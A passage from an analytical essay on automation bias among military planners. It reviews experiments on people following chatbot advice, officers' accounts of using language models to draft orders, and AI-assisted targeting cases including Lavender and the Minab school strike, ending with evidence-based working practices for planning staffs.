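Rewards and feedback led people to correct more of the chatbot's errors. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of their 450 online participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants still followed wrong advice more than half the time, but they corrected 37.1 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, about twice the share in the comparison group. The break-even point rose to about 83 per cent.

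The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them worked. This matters for officers, who have far more at stake than 20 cents but seldom learn quickly whether a judgement was right. A planner who recommends the northern site may wait days to learn that it was a mistake, and if the commander chooses the southern one, she will never find out. If feedback produced most of the improvement, high stakes will not protect a staff from following bad advice.

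Officers might do better or worse than these participants for other reasons. They know their profession, which should help them catch a bad movement table. But each puzzle had one short answer that anyone could verify with a little algebra, while most faults in machine-written mission analysis are omissions, which a reader can't find by checking what is on the page.

### The thirty-second limit

Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in their second experiment, which had 485 participants. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the others had no time limit. The rates of following advice in this table cover the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

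| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed correct advice | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 74.6% | 72.3% |

People under time pressure followed wrong advice about as often as people with plenty of time. But when Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

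Both results can be true because people can also reject the chatbot's answer and give a wrong one of their own. This happened on 13.8 per cent of the relevant puzzles under time pressure, about eight percentage points more than without it. Successful corrections fell by about twelve points, to 6.2 per cent. Some of the failures may be puzzles on which time ran out, which the researchers counted as wrong.

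So the time limit stopped people from finding a better answer more than it made them obedient. A major reading a draft at five in the morning could be in the same position. She may sense that something is wrong with the northern site but have no time to work out an alternative. A rule telling her to be sceptical would not help much, but another hour or a half-finished plan of her own might.

The size of the effect won't carry over to staff work. A division staff planning a river crossing has hours rather than the thirty seconds these participants had, but it also has far more to check. Experiments with puzzles can't show how many hours are enough.

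### Friend or foe

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person made ten identifications, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the person could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether its advice was right, and whether it was described as thoroughly tested or still in training.

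People with a moderate background in AI, measured by their combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, relied on the AI the most. They switched their answers 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most inclined to rely on it too much.

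The curve suggests that a short course could make officers more reliant on the tool than no course at all. Players in the November 2025 Leavenworth wargame had two hours of AI instruction, which might have put a complete beginner near the peak. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign people to learn about AI, and those who already knew more may have differed in other ways, so the effect of a course can't be predicted from their study. The low reliance at the top of the scale was also measured in few people, since three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest recorded score was 0.86.

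The 20, 25 and 16 per cent figures count every switch, whether or not the AI's advice was correct. They therefore measure reliance rather than automation bias. Someone who drops a wrong answer because the AI is right has used it well, and reliance is excessive only if people also follow bad advice.

In the study's harder rounds, which gave people less time and a more obscured aircraft, they switched answers more often than in the easier rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after advice from an AI and about 4.1 points after advice from a human. The harder rounds always came last, so tiredness may explain part of the increase. Since the increase was similar for both kinds of adviser, a staff officer who defers to an AI late at night might have deferred just as readily to a confident colleague.

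Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in because junior personnel would do this kind of identification. That is reasonable for a task that has two possible answers and requires no training, but it doesn't extend to planners, who spend years learning to judge whether a scheme of manoeuvre will work.

The right response to an AI's answer in planning is often to admit ignorance and ask someone, rather than to accept or reject the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who saw an AI's answer were less willing to say they didn't know, even when the answer was wrong and the researchers paid them for accuracy. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI would almost always be wrong, so the study doesn't show whether a mostly reliable tool has the same effect. If it does, a major who would once have told her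 commander that she had to ask the engineers about a bridge might give him the AI's estimate instead.

### What workers report about their own thinking

The best-known survey of office workers is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee, Sarkar and five colleagues; six of the seven work at Microsoft Research. They recruited 319 people online who used generative AI in their jobs and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Many said they had shifted from doing tasks to overseeing them, which meant checking facts and fitting the output to their needs.

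The respondents also named things that stopped them from thinking critically, including time pressure and difficulty improving the AI's answers on unfamiliar subjects. That difficulty may also have affected the Marine students, who were most eager to use their tool in jobs they didn't know.

These self-reports describe effort and can't show that anyone's ability declined. People who skip a check may not remember skipping it. Easy tasks could also explain the link between trusting the AI and thinking less, since they give people good reason to do both. The respondents are adults who use AI for real work, so they resemble a military staff more than schoolchildren would. But the survey covers only what they noticed about themselves, and an officer who has stopped understanding her plans may not notice until others do.

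### Taking the tool away

Testing people after the AI is gone gives better evidence about skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in randomised trials with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first trial, online workers solved twelve fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, while a control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of them and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

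That 17-point gap is too large because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed many weak participants from the control group but few from the AI group, where the chatbot could supply the answers. They fixed this in a second trial by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 6 points, 71 per cent against 77, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. They report the same general pattern in a third trial on reading comprehension.

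The smaller gap is still notable because it appeared after about 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people come to expect immediate answers and lose the habit of working through difficulty. A simpler explanation is that people who suddenly lose a convenient tool are annoyed and try less hard for a few minutes. The trials did not penalize wrong answers, so participants had little reason to keep trying, unlike officers planning a real operation.

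An immediate drop in performance, whatever its cause, still matters for whether a staff can work when its tool fails, because removing the AI without warning resembles a network failure halfway through planning. Only a test some weeks later would show whether any skill had been lost.

In the second trial, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group's 77. This is weak evidence that officers should ask for hints, because participants chose for themselves how to use the tool. Participants in the AI group who never used it solved 89 per cent. The AI can't explain their higher score, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. Those who asked for hints may also have been better or more determined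 than those who asked for answers.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation, because participants chose whether to ask for AI help. Those who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The study's useful finding is that people's scores with help overestimated what they could do alone afterwards.

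Other trials mostly point the same way, with exceptions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several of them:

- High-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice and worse in a later test without it, compared with students who had no AI. A version designed as a tutor largely removed the harm.
- Programmers whom researchers gave AI at random showed less mastery of an unfamiliar software library afterwards. How they used the AI seemed to matter.
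- Another study found that AI helped while people had it, and detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting learning afterwards.

The same review cautions that these results don't establish a lasting loss of skill. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students who used generative AI for mathematics problems spent less time on them and retained less. The paper contrasts this with calculators, which do a narrow calculation and leave the reasoning to the student. By that distinction, a staff loses little skill when software adds up its fuel requirement, but may lose a great deal when the software also decides where to cross.

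Because these trials studied students and programmers who were learning something new, their results apply better to officers at a staff college, or a captain in her first planning job, than to a colonel who has planned twenty operations. They show AI interfering with learning, not experts losing skills they already have. Evidence about experts comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, which reported a risk that their performance without AI had worsened. Like officers, doctors train for years and do high-stakes work, but they look for abnormalities many times a day, while a staff may plan one large operation a year. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else that changed over the same period may explain the result.

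These trials offer little support for Wilcox and Metcalf's stronger claim that AI, used in the right way, builds planners' judgement. The tutor for high-school students and the requests for hints helped, but they only brought people back to roughly the level of those who had no AI.

### From one reviewer to a staff

In the experiments by Shaw and Nave, Horowitz and Kahn, and Liu and colleagues, each person decided alone. A draft order, by contrast, passes through several officers. More readers will catch more mistakes, but they will also raise more mistaken objections.

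Suppose three officers each object to 20 per cent of bad drafts and 7 per cent of sound ones, close to the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If they judge independently, 49 per cent of the bad drafts (1 − 0.8³) and 20 per cent of the sound ones (1 − 0.93³) will draw at least one objection. If 90 drafts in 100 are sound to begin with, and any objection repairs a bad draft or spoils a sound one, a single reviewer would leave about 86 sound plans and three would leave about 77.

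If the three officers instead discuss each objection, rejecting three quarters of the mistaken objections and keeping all the valid ones, about 90 of the plans will be sound. That is no better than the machine alone, but the staff will have fixed nearly half of the bad drafts, which may include the dangerous ones. These figures are invented, and they assume that the officers judge independently. If all three read the same fluent draft first, or if the colonel has already praised it, they may miss the same flaws and do little better than one officer would.

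A team's advantage therefore depends on whether its members can tell a good objection from a bad one. The engineer who says the bridge will take seven hours can explain how she worked it out, and the operations officer can check her figure against last month's exercise, whereas the online workers with a fraction problem had nobody to ask. Researchers could find out how much this kind of discussion helps by giving staff teams and single officers the same AI drafts, some with known flaws, and recording which objections each team raised, which it accepted and why.

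## Reports from working headquarters and from war

Unlike volunteers solving puzzles, military staffs write plans that soldiers have to carry out. A few officers have published accounts of using language models on these staffs, and journalists and investigators have described AI-assisted targeting in two wars.

### A brigade that dictated its orders

The captains from the 101st Airborne Division who kept AI away from their commander's decisions used it for a good deal else. Their Modern War Institute article describes their brigade's rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where Army units train for large battles. The staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. It did so while leaving two thirds of the time to its battalions, so it must have had about 69 hours or more for each mission. The captains found AI most valuable in five jobs:

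1. When the division's order arrived, a tool extracted the tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. The brigade sent its battalions a full warning order within an hour.
2. In mission analysis, another tool turned the documents into a structured draft. Officers still had to confirm the essential tasks and judge the assumptions and risks.
3. A third use turned officers' speech into a written order.
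4. Once the staff had settled the scheme of manoeuvre, a tool drafted timelines, paragraphs of the order and synchronisation tables. It also took over much of the work of keeping these products consistent after each change.
5. The brigade's executive officer had a tool write awkward questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through thirty minutes early. He took them to the meeting where the staff synchronised the plan.

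The captains consider the speech tool the most important. Twelve hours into planning a defence, the lead plans officer put on a headset, stood between a whiteboard and a map, and talked through the operation in sequence for twenty minutes. The intelligence and fire support officers added details from their fields. Thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft in the Army's format. The captains argue that officers think through tactics by talking, and that converting the talk into doctrinal prose takes hours and loses some of the commander's meaning.

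Dictation suits the military centaur well. The plans officer had built the concept by hand with the commander and the operations officer, so he could have defended it without the computer. But twenty minutes of speech at 140 words a minute comes to only about 2,800 words. If the order is longer than that, the rest came from other documents or from the model.

The captains report serious errors in the drafts: wrong unit designations, phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate an advance) in reverse sequence, and plausible names for control measures that did not exist in the original order. Some time and distance calculations were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The section chiefs caught these mistakes because they refused to treat the output as already checked, and the captains credit training and discipline for that.

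However, they could list only the errors that somebody caught. An officer can find every fault on their list by comparing the draft with the map or the division's order. A missing implied task is much harder to find, and omissions were the main fault in the tests of machine-written mission analysis. The captains say that extracting tasks by machine was less error-prone than scanning the order by eye, but they give no count of errors. A brigade could get a count by having an officer extract tasks from the same order by hand and comparing the two lists.

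One of the three captains was the brigade's innovation officer, so he had a stake in the result. The captains say that most brigades are slower, but they include no comparison group and don't report whether the orders worked better once the battalions carried them out. They acknowledge that their tools ran on a connected, unclassified network that nobody was attacking, and they warn about staffs becoming so dependent on their tools that they can't plan without them.

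A US Army headquarters in Vicenza, Italy, took up that problem in a crisis-planning wargame that used Maven. Military Times quotes Robin Kuo, a planner there, asking how a staff should practise for the AI suddenly going offline. The Army released few details, so outsiders can't tell how well the staff coped. No comparable account by a planner in an allied headquarters appears to be public.

### Tidy plans at US Forces Japan

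*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes a headquarters whose goals were much harder to define than those of a brigade preparing a defence. Christopher Denzel is a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, which has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often all at once. These jobs rest on different legal authorities and have different measures of success. Denzel and his colleagues were writing a campaign plan, which sets out how a command will pursue its objectives over a long period.

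The planners worked mostly on classified networks, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model inside Maven, and also tried other firms' models through Ask Sage. They used the models to define the command's roles, missions and functions. Each version was orderly and easy to defend, but each went wrong in a different place, usually by making one role subordinate to another. Because new versions took little effort, the planners could produce several and examine where and why each one failed. In the end they advised the commander to stop looking for a single description and accept three roles, each with its own missions and functions.

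Denzel concludes that AI "raised the floor" by making competent plans quick to produce and revise, but that it can't settle which objective should take priority when they conflict. Without human direction, he writes, the models produce evenly weighted objectives and balanced lines of effort. Such a plan can look finished before anyone has decided what to give up. He says he has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision.

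This is believable, partly because Denzel writes as a regular user who wants staffs to keep using the tools. It also resembles the way a fluent recommendation can hide the weights in a decision matrix. But when he claims that algorithms cannot set priorities, he doesn't separate authority from ability. The commander must choose between readiness and diplomacy because he is accountable for the choice, and better models won't change that. A model might still argue well for one ranking. Denzel says that better prompts or data would not fix the problem, but he doesn't describe a test of this. Planners could test it by telling a model that the command has lost a third of its staff and asking it to defend what it would drop.

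By accepting three roles, the commander in Denzel's example could set priorities within each one. But the example also leaves out the hardest choice, deciding which role comes first when all three need the same officers in the same week.

### A task that failed at every stage

Canter, a civilian strategic planner at the Pentagon, gives an example of a bad assignment that a good tool could do little to fix. He was told to merge separate streams of operational and intelligence reporting into a new decision-support tool by a fixed date. A deputy head of the department had signed the memo a few days before leaving office, and it listed no points of contact. Several offices received the task by mistake and each held it for days, so it was weeks overdue when Canter got it. The idea was new and still needed original thought. It relied on technical infrastructure that did not exist, and it required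 so much reporting from senior executives that they had a reason to oppose it. Nobody was assigned to oversee the work afterwards.

Canter thinks automation would have improved the routing and the analysis but would not have saved the project. He suspects that too much automation would have made a bad idea look legitimate. He says a tool with access to organisation charts and regulations will consistently route tasks better than a person. He reports no trial, but the claim is plausible because the charts often contain the right answer and misrouted tasks come back.

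Canter considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate. He wants officers to work out the central questions themselves before using AI for the details, because otherwise a staff may be unable to explain its conclusion beyond the text it pasted. He also suggests using a tool to generate arguments against the plan. That might have helped in this case if it had raised the question of who owned the task after the deputy left, although somebody with authority would still have had to act on the answer. All of this rests on one failure, which Canter chose because it was so complete, and he is guessing at what AI would have changed.

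### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Targeting has produced far more evidence from war than planning has. A targeting staff finds possible targets, confirms what they are, removes those it may not lawfully attack, ranks the rest and assigns weapons to them.

The best-known claim about efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco writes that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff.

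Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets, the speed of each decision or the share of decisions that were correct. The two headcounts also may not cover the same thing. The 2,000 may include people who supported the Iraq cell from outside it, while the 20 excludes the engineers who worked beside the soldiers and the staff of at least 21 companies that contributed to the system. The corps also achieved its result in exercises, which ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, with no enemy trying to deceive it.

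Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, without naming them, and watched one exercise in June 2023. Many of the interviewees had built or championed the system. She studied how the Army bought and developed the software, and deliberately left out details of how it works in operations. The study makes it likely that Maven lets a much smaller cell do the work, but it isn't enough evidence for a hundredfold reduction.

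Much of the saving seems to come from having software move information. Before Maven, as Probasco describes it, people collected images, asked for permission and matched munitions to targets by hand. Maven highlights images for analysts and carries requests through the chain of command. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called Maven "revolutionary" in a video posted by Palantir and said that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, according to ABC17 News. He was praising a product in its maker's video, but the explanation makes sense.

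Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per target, or 36 seconds if two people had to look at every target. Probasco does report one sign of real supervision. Operators still looked at enough of the images to notice when the algorithms' accuracy had fallen, and they switched those algorithms off.

Wilcox and Pfaff wrote in December 2025 that neither doctrine nor the Army's other fire support staffs had yet changed to reflect the corps' results. They argue that a headquarters can't go from many people to a few without changing how those people think and work together.

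### Lavender and the figure of twenty seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, a system they said the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza for assassination. Fortune (2024) reported that the publications had also shared their material with the Guardian. Their account comes from six intelligence officers. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a project at Utrecht University, the officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak.

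According to the passage on human review reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen a name or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. This figure is one officer's estimate of a personal routine, though later writers have presented it as an average for the whole system.

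The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said that the data are only advisory and that humans still make the key decisions. The military's statement and the officer's account could both be literally true, since they conflict only over whether a person who approves a name in twenty seconds has exercised any judgement.

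Checking a target's sex does little to test whether Lavender has picked the right person. The +972 report put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 would be wrong, and confirming that a target is a man would not reveal that he is the wrong man. Such a limited check is attractive partly because it saves time. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, and at ten minutes each they take nearly 6,200. Nobody has shown that officers reviewed every name, so these totals indicate only the size of the task.

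Accounts from six people with direct experience are better evidence than an account from one, and the six had good reason to stay anonymous. But they may have had grievances or seen only some units. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the military's records of who reviewed each name, what they looked at and for how long.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later counted 157. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported more than 150, including at least 123 children.

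Investigators outside the Pentagon have established that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the school was inside the compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. Reuters found that the school had its own website. The UN-backed mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, though that finding is not binding on any court.

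The Pentagon opened its own inquiry in March. By late October it had not published the report, although officials told reporters that it had been nearly complete for months. Officially, the investigation continues. The public knows about its findings only from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Other outlets have repeated Bloomberg's account, so their stories do not independently confirm it.

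According to these officials, flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI all contributed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

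According to the officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the order for an overwhelming opening assault left the staff less time than usual to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the personnel who work on protecting civilians. Some members of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, one source told Bloomberg.

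If the officials are right, this is a less obvious form of automation bias. People took the absence of a warning as a sign that a person or a system had checked, rather than overruling evidence in front of them.

Maven's other contributions are less clear. The Washington Post reported that it generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Military Times reported that Anthropic's Claude, inside Maven, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. That drafting is close to ordinary staff work, and a wrong database entry would not make a justification read any worse.

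Reports differ on whether Maven proposed the school. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) says a former senior official cautioned the Post against assuming this, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. Both accounts could be correct, because software can recommend a site that people put on a list long ago.

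No published evidence shows that an AI system decided on the strike by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. The retired general David Petraeus gave his opinion in October that a human had done so here. Former officials told Semafor that humans were to blame and AI was not, because people had supplied the stale data. That account separates the roles of people and software too sharply, because people failed to correct the database and also seem to have relied on software to notice the failure.

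The pace of the campaign does not explain everything either. Staffs prepare many targets long before a war and work on them in parallel, so the average of one target every 86 seconds (a thousand in 24 hours) does not show how long anyone spent on the school. If the analyst wrote that note in 2019, the military had almost seven years to correct the entry. A slower final approval would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to look at a recent image.

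At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control as AI does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Critics there said the concern extended beyond weapons that choose their own targets, which Directive 3000.09 governs most closely. Their argument was about control in general and did not establish what Maven had done at Minab.

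David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who supports the tools, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. On the public evidence, AI supported that process at Minab but did not control it. The distinction matters legally, but it would not have led anyone to look at the photograph.

Better access to records might not settle such cases. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, reporters and others pressed the Pentagon about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, and it replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. The decisive record for Minab would show whether Maven ranked the site, what it displayed, and which images the approving officer opened. If the system kept no such record, even the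 full report may not establish what part Maven played.

### From targets to plans

A recent photograph can show whether a building is still a barracks, but not whether a division should cross a river in the north or the south. A targeting staff also repeats similar decisions hundreds of times a day, while a division may write one crossing order in a week. The twenty-second reviews in Gaza therefore do not show how long officers spend on a draft order, and the corps' smaller targeting cell does not show how few people can plan a campaign. The savings in targeting came largely from passing information along. In planning, the closest match is the captains' fourth job, keeping timelines and tables consistent, rather than inventing a course of action.

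Tests of the models alone would not fill the gap. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that such tests reveal little about how people use a system under time pressure in a hierarchy, where over-reliance and anchoring cause harm. Minab is therefore useful to planners, even though the task was different. The failure that officials describe could easily happen in a planning staff. For example, an engineer's warning about a weak bridge might be stored in a system that the planning tool doesn't search. An officer could then spend two hours checking the draft and find nothing wrong, unless she asked the engineer.

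Targeting also shows that the time a tool saves can go into more thought or more output. The captains at Fort Polk say they spent their saved hours thinking about the fight. In the Iran campaign, a faster targeting process coincided with more than 1,000 strikes in a day, and officials said the staffs had less time for each list. Either could happen in a planning staff. Suppose a staff has ten hours, and spends six drafting a plan and four thinking about it. If a tool cuts the drafting to one hour, the staff has nine hours to think about the plan. But if the commander responds by asking for five plans, drafting takes five hours and each plan gets one hour of thought instead of four.

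## Working practices for planners and the evidence behind them

How a staff works largely determines whether it uses the hours a tool saves to think or to produce more. Writers on the military centaur, and officers who use the tools, recommend habits that should leave planners able to explain and change their own plans. Experiments support a few of these habits, though the participants were civilians doing short tasks. Others are based on what instructors or officers saw in an exercise, and some are the opinions of experienced people.

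### Framing the problem before prompting

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to spend time on a problem before they give it to the model. A planner would read the order with the tool closed and write down what the mission requires, what she is assuming, and two or three rough options. Her notes help her see what the model's draft has left out and make her less likely to consider only the plan it proposes.

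The closest test is *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). The researchers asked 393 online participants to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted if lawsuits against it were dropped. Participants read seven documents of uneven reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. They were randomly assigned 10 or 30 minutes, and access to a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of that time, the final third, all of it or none of it. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about their reliability, and lost points for made-up content, repetition and writing errors.

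| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who started alone scored about a point higher than those who had the chatbot from the start when given 30 minutes, but lower when given 10. This reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the differences among the 30-minute groups could be. Participants also summarised the documents from memory, which tests a planner's recall in much the same way as a commander's questions do. Among those given 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout scored about 2 out of 7 on this task, against 3 for people without it.

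In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who used a model before thinking of their own ideas ended up with ideas closer to the model's than people who used it afterwards. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from existing research that making people commit to a judgement before they see a machine's reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in single decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 participants judging the risk of psychiatric violence, in which three measures to make people think first failed. A rule to think first may help least with the planners who most need it, because the measures failed especially with people who didn't enjoy hard thinking.

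A headquarters can design its tools to encourage planners to form their own view first. RealClearWire's *Stimulating Creativity in Human Machine Teams* (2026) points out that common prompting techniques don't require users to contribute their own ideas. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes research on designs in which people read the material, highlight it and form a view first. A staff could similarly start its standard prompt with blank fields for the planner's problem statement and assumptions, although a planner could still fill them with a few careless words.

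Some officers consult the model first. In *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major*, Champion (2025), an Army lieutenant colonel, suggests asking a model for a problem statement and an outline mission analysis brief before the staff's first planning session. Much of his advice concerns meeting summaries and slides, where starting with the model does little harm. A problem statement is riskier to hand over because the rest of the plan depends on it. Champion himself warns that poor use turns the tool into a "Cognitive Couch" and reminds officers that their name is still on the product.

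### Asking for objections before asking for a draft

Once a planner has a rough plan, she can ask the model how the plan might fail before asking it to write anything. She remains the author, and answering the objections makes her work out why she believes in the plan.

Zhi and colleagues' experiment gives this some indirect support. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot only at the end made about as many arguments as those without it, but their essays were less one-sided. The average gap between arguments for and against the offer was 3.42, compared with 4.41. Eight of the people who got the chatbot at the end had argued only against the offer, and they added about two arguments in its favour that the chatbot had also given them. However, people typically asked the chatbot for advice or for pros and cons, and nobody had told it to attack an essay.

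The officers' evidence comes from observation. The brigade executive officer at Fort Polk used machine-written questions in his synchronisation meeting. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a student staff group at Leavenworth that had no intelligence officer and used Anthropic's Claude in an exercise. As 40 scripted reports came in, the students had to decide which of five plans the enemy was following. When they disagreed with Claude, they challenged it to prove its claim or had to show it why it was wrong.

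Claude eventually put the chance of an envelopment at 60 to 65 per cent. The students gave more weight than Claude did to the enemy's heavy bridging equipment on another approach, which pointed to a different plan. They left Claude's assessment alone so it would keep giving them an opposing view. Noll, a student in the group, and McConnell, a professor at the college, believe that debating with Claude deepened the students' understanding. They don't report testing this or say which plan the enemy was following.

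A model asked for objections will produce some against any plan, even a good one. A staff can limit this problem by requiring each objection to cite a fact or a paragraph of the order and setting aside those that don't.

### Comparing, tracing and calculating

Chapa and Cantu recommend that planning teams compare their work with the model's at fixed checkpoints, such as initial mission analysis, course of action comparison and risk assessment, using prompts prepared in advance. They drew this advice from the Marine exercises, and it aims to keep teams using the tool. A checkpoint protects understanding only if the staff finishes its own analysis first and somebody records where it differs from the model's. Noll and McConnell's group came close to this by having Claude update a tracker about every ten reports, which the students then debated. Denzel would have staffs go further and show the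 commander where each machine-made framing of the problem fails, so that he can see which choice is his. Each comparison takes a meeting, and an officer with only a minute for it can do little more than agree.

Tracing means following a fact in the draft back to the document it came from. Noll and McConnell's group gave Claude standing instructions to cite its sources and stop and ask when information was missing or contradictory. Such instructions make checking easier, but a model can still cite the wrong paragraph. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Planners will therefore probably not check a citation that gives only a manual's title. A citation should take them straight to the right paragraph, with its date visible.

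In their Modern War Institute article, the brigade captains also call for one authoritative version of each document and a named officer to validate each type of product. They say a brigade that adopts AI without these controls is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. That is a strong claim to base on a single rotation, but naming an officer takes little effort and prevents each officer from assuming that another has checked. Since nobody can trace every fact to its source, the staff should start with those that could ruin the plan, such as bridge limits, road closures and unit locations. Tracing won't find what the draft omitted, so the planner still needs her own notes.

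Using calculation software for arithmetic has the firmest basis of these practices, because anyone can check the results. Wilcox and Pfaff saw Donovan guess movement times, and the captains found errors of up to an hour. In their Modern War Institute article, Barry and Wilcox estimate that a talented planner needs several hours to work out how long a brigade will take to drive from an airport to its positions and how much fuel and ammunition it will use. Once built and tested, a spreadsheet does this almost immediately. The planner should still make a rough estimate by hand, because entering a wrong distance in the spreadsheet will produce wrong results.

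### Explaining the plan, breaking the model and rehearsing without it

The person who will brief the plan should first explain it to another officer, with the draft and the AI tool closed. This takes about ten minutes, and the other officer needs to know enough to ask awkward questions.

Nobody appears to have tested this with planners, but one experiment supports part of it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group identified an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another said what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button.

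Identifying an assumption reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load, but participants thought answering a what-if question was more helpful. Doing both exercises may have been ineffective or even harmful, so a long list of questions isn't necessarily better than a single good question. Zhi and colleagues found a similar mismatch between people's perceptions and their results. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between groups, even though the groups' essays differed a good deal. This is a good reason to have a colleague judge the planner's explanation instead of asking the planner whether she feels ready.

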